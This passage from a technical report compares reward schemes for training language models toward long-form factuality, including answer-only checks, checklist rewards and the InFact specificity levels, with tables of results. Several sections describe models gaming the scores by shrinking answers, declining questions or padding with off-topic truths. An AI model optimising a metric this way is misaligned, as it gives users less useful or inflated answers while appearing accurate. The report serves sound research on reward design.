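Wang and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, in two ways. One method checked only the final answer, while the other also had the model summarise its reasoning and checked that summary. The table shows correct and incorrect claims per answer, calculated from the published claim counts and accuracies. The questions in Facts Grounding are about a supplied document.

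| Model and benchmark | Before training | Answer checked | Answer and reasoning summary checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore biographies | 4.8 / 11.8 | 2.7 / 2.5 | 6.1 / 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 / 2.3 | 10.8 / 0.4 | 14.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Facts Grounding | 7.1 / 1.4 | 4.2 / 0.3 | 3.9 / 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore biographies | 3.8 / 15.9 | 3.1 / 6.5 | 3.1 / 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 / 3.6 | 14.4 / 1.5 | 14.5 / 1.4 |
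| MiMo-7B, Facts Grounding | 12.1 / 2.1 | 5.9 / 0.3 | 5.1 / 0.3 |

On biographies, Qwen3-4B's claim accuracy rose from 28.7 to 52.2 percent when only the answer was checked. But the number of claims per biography fell from 16.6 to 5.2, including about two fewer correct claims. With the reasoning summary, accuracy reached 75.7 percent and correct claims rose to 6.1, the only increase in correct claims among the twelve comparisons.

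Some of this shrinkage is sensible. The trained Qwen3-4B models declined to answer about 30 percent of the biography prompts, where many of their claims would have been false. If the average of 5.2 claims counts each refusal as zero, the biographies they wrote contained about 7.4. The shrinkage on LongFact is harder to defend. Qwen3-4B was already about 90 percent accurate there, and the answer-only version made 9.5 fewer correct claims per answer and 1.9 fewer incorrect ones.

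Wang and colleagues recognised the problem and compared the density penalty with two alternatives:

| Countermeasure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Density penalty | A language model rates how much information the answer gives | Stable accuracy, but short answers |
| Informative win rate | A bonus if a judge finds the answer more informative than the untuned model's, ignoring accuracy | No meaningful increase in claims |
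| Claim-count ratio | A score from 0 to 1 for the number of claims relative to the untuned model's answer | More claims late in training, but the lowest accuracy on all three benchmarks |

They suggest that the win-rate bonus failed because the untuned model's long answers had so many errors that the judge kept choosing the short ones, even though its task was to compare information. The claim-count ratio has a simpler flaw. It is based on T, the total number of claims, so a false claim raises it as much as a true one.

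### Rewarding facts the model can already state

Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, reward recall of particular facts instead of the number of claims. The facts come from the checklists they built from the base model's own verified claims. The main part of the reward is

$$R=w_1R_{\text{list}}+w_2P_{\text{list}}+w_3\bar{s},\qquad P_{\text{list}}=\frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}}+N_{\text{contradictory}}}$$

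The three weights add up to 1. R_list is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly, and P_list is the share it gets right among the items it covers. s̄ is the average estimated truthfulness of all the answer's claims, including those not on the checklist. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalise format errors and answers longer than 850 tokens.

A separate model supplies the truthfulness estimates. Li and colleagues trained it on the base model's claims, labelled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia, and it classified 83 percent of a balanced test set correctly. Training requires no searches, which cuts the time to compute rewards from 1,056 seconds per step with FActScore to 127. Preparing the checklists and the scoring models takes about 20 hours, but developers can reuse them.

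The table shows the effect of changing each term's weight for Qwen2.5-14B trained directly from its base version. Recall uses K = 32 for LongWiki and K = 64 for LongFact.

| Weights: list recall, list precision, truthfulness | Biographies, FActScore (%) | LongWiki, recall / precision | LongFact, recall / precision | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8 | 0.661 / 0.435 | 0.614 / 0.685 | – |
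| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8 | 0.678 / 0.424 | 0.729 / 0.672 | 95.0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 55.7 | 0.695 / 0.490 | 0.748 / 0.689 | 96.4 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2 | 0.681 / 0.552 | 0.776 / 0.704 | 94.6 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5 | 0.434 / 0.679 | 0.642 / 0.761 | 49.2 |

With no weight on truthfulness, the model covered more facts but became slightly less precise on LongWiki and LongFact. With no weight on recall, it became much more precise but lost a third of its recall on LongWiki. List precision did not prevent that loss, because an answer can skip a listed fact without lowering P_list. With a weight of one quarter on recall, precision rose on both benchmarks and recall did not fall on either.

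The method also worked on an instruction-tuned model, the kind that most often lost supported claims in the DPO experiments. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's recall on LongFact rose from 0.412 to 0.686, which at K = 64 means at least 17 more supported claims per answer. Its precision rose from 0.788 to 0.808.

A much simpler reward achieved a large part of this. In another set of runs, Li and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned model as their DPO baseline. One baseline combined FActScore with a reward for the number of claims. They also ranked pairs for DPO with both FActScore and their own reward.

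| Training | LongWiki, recall / precision | LongFact, recall / precision | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.503 / 0.532 | 0.403 / 0.760 | – |
| Online, FActScore | 0.472 / 0.647 | 0.406 / 0.780 | 29.6 |
| Online, FActScore and claim count | 0.616 / 0.568 | 0.652 / 0.757 | 70.3 |
| Online, checklist reward | 0.663 / 0.597 | 0.668 / 0.783 | 79.3 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by FActScore | 0.502 / 0.538 | 0.407 / 0.765 | 47.2 |
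| DPO, pairs ranked by checklist reward | 0.505 / 0.584 | 0.432 / 0.779 | 56.9 |

Rewarding the claim count raised recall over online training on FActScore alone by about three quarters as much as the checklist did on LongWiki, and by over nine tenths as much on LongFact. The checklist lost less precision, however. The win rates need some caution because the judge was told to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which favours longer ones.

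The two DPO rows are the most direct evidence on preference pairs. Both methods took eight sampled answers per question and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Ranking by the checklist reward instead of FActScore gave better precision on both benchmarks, slightly better recall on LongFact (at least 1.6 more supported claims per answer) and a win rate almost ten points higher. But this comparison can't show that the new ranking prevents shrinkage, because the FActScore pairs hadn't caused any on these benchmarks. The checklist reward also raised LongFact recall much less through offline pairs (0.029) than through online training (0.265).

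Checklists are also limited because they give a model no recall credit for a correct fact outside the list. This is useful when the fact is off-topic, though not when it is relevant but rare.

### Preferring the more specific answer

None of these rewards directly distinguishes "born in 1955" from "born in the 1950s", unless a checklist happens to specify the year. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) trains models to prefer the more specific correct answer. Each of its 3,000 questions has correct answers sorted into levels, with level 1 the most specific. For Barack Obama's birthplace, level 1 names the hospital, level 2 names Honolulu, and a later level names the United States. A correct answer at level j earns 1/√j, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1.

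They used these scores both to rank pairs for DPO and as a reward for PPO, an online algorithm, and the two methods gave similar results on the one model they compared. In principle, the methods can treat a risky detail differently. Suppose a model can reliably give the decade of someone's birth but not the year, with the year at level 1 and the decade at level 2. Stating the decade earns 0.71. Under an online reward, guessing the year earns more on average only if the guess is right at least 85 percent of the time. In a preference pair, a correct year beats the decade and a wrong year loses to it, regardless of the difference in score, so the year wins most pairs if it is right more than half the time.

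Before the preference stage, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned each model to give a more informative answer when its own answer was correct and to decline when it was wrong. After both stages, Llama-3.1-8B's informativeness score on questions with several levels of detail rose from 53.4 to 64.2, and its accuracy rose from 61.1 to 74.8 percent. Fine-tuning on the most informative answers alone raised the two scores only to 58.0 and 71.5. On questions that call for a list, recall nearly doubled, from 8.9 to 17.4 percent, while precision stayed at about 22 percent.

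On other short-answer tests, part of the gain in precision came from declining to answer some questions. On TriviaQA, the share of Llama's answers that were correct rose from 53.5 to 70.1 percent. But it answered only about two thirds of the questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 53.5 to 47.2 percent.

The training may also have introduced a length confound in the opposite direction. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the tuned model's errors, and in 13 percent of them its answer was much longer than the original model's. They suspect the tuned model had learned that longer answers are more informative. For list questions, their training data ranks the full list above any part of it, so the preferred answer is usually longer. This work covers short answers, and sorting every claim in a biography by level of detail would take far more work.

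### What each score would choose in a pair

The next table applies four scores to answers A and B and to three variations. F1@26 uses the K that Song and colleagues set for biographies. "F minus errors" subtracts the number of unsupported claims from the number of supported ones. The last two columns give Chen and colleagues' reward without the judge, for the two positive values of λ they tested.

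| Answer | Correct / all claims | F/T | F1@26 | F minus errors | Chen, λ = 0.01 | Chen, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe claim | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| A | 9 / 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| B | 15 / 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| B, with three errors corrected | 18 / 20 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 16 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| B, with 20 off-topic truths added | 35 / 40 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 30 | 0.89 | 1.21 |

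Precision ranks A above B, while F1@26 and F minus errors rank B above A. Chen and colleagues' reward also ranks A higher at both values of λ, and would rank B higher only if λ were above 0.22. The reward penalises extreme brevity, moving the single safe claim from first place to last, but it ranks ordinary answers much as precision does.

The scores rank A and B differently because they differ in how reliable an extra claim must be to raise A's expected score. This threshold is 90 percent under precision, 81 percent under Chen and colleagues' reward with λ at 0.01, 73 percent with λ at 0.1, 50 percent under F minus errors and 25 percent under F1@26. Six of B's ten extra claims are correct, so B wins only under the last two scores, whose thresholds are below 60 percent. Choosing a score therefore means deciding how many errors a reader should accept in exchange for more facts.

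Padding B with true but off-topic facts makes it the top answer under every score except precision, although with λ at 0.01 it leads corrected B by only 0.003. None of these formulas measures relevance. A judge might notice the padding. A checklist would give the added facts no recall credit, but these facts could still raise the average truthfulness.

Scores with low thresholds can also replace one claim-count confound with another. Suppose each claim is correct with probability 0.8, as in the earlier comparison of a 5-claim and a 20-claim answer. The short answer wins slightly more often under precision, but the long one wins more than 98 percent of the time under F minus errors. The long answer should win if the model can make 20 claims of that quality. But a model trained on such pairs can learn to write more on every subject, including those it knows little about, and with fixed pairs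 no new score corrects this. Matching the pairs on length or claim count would remove this bias, but also discard most of the pairs in which the score rewards extra detail.
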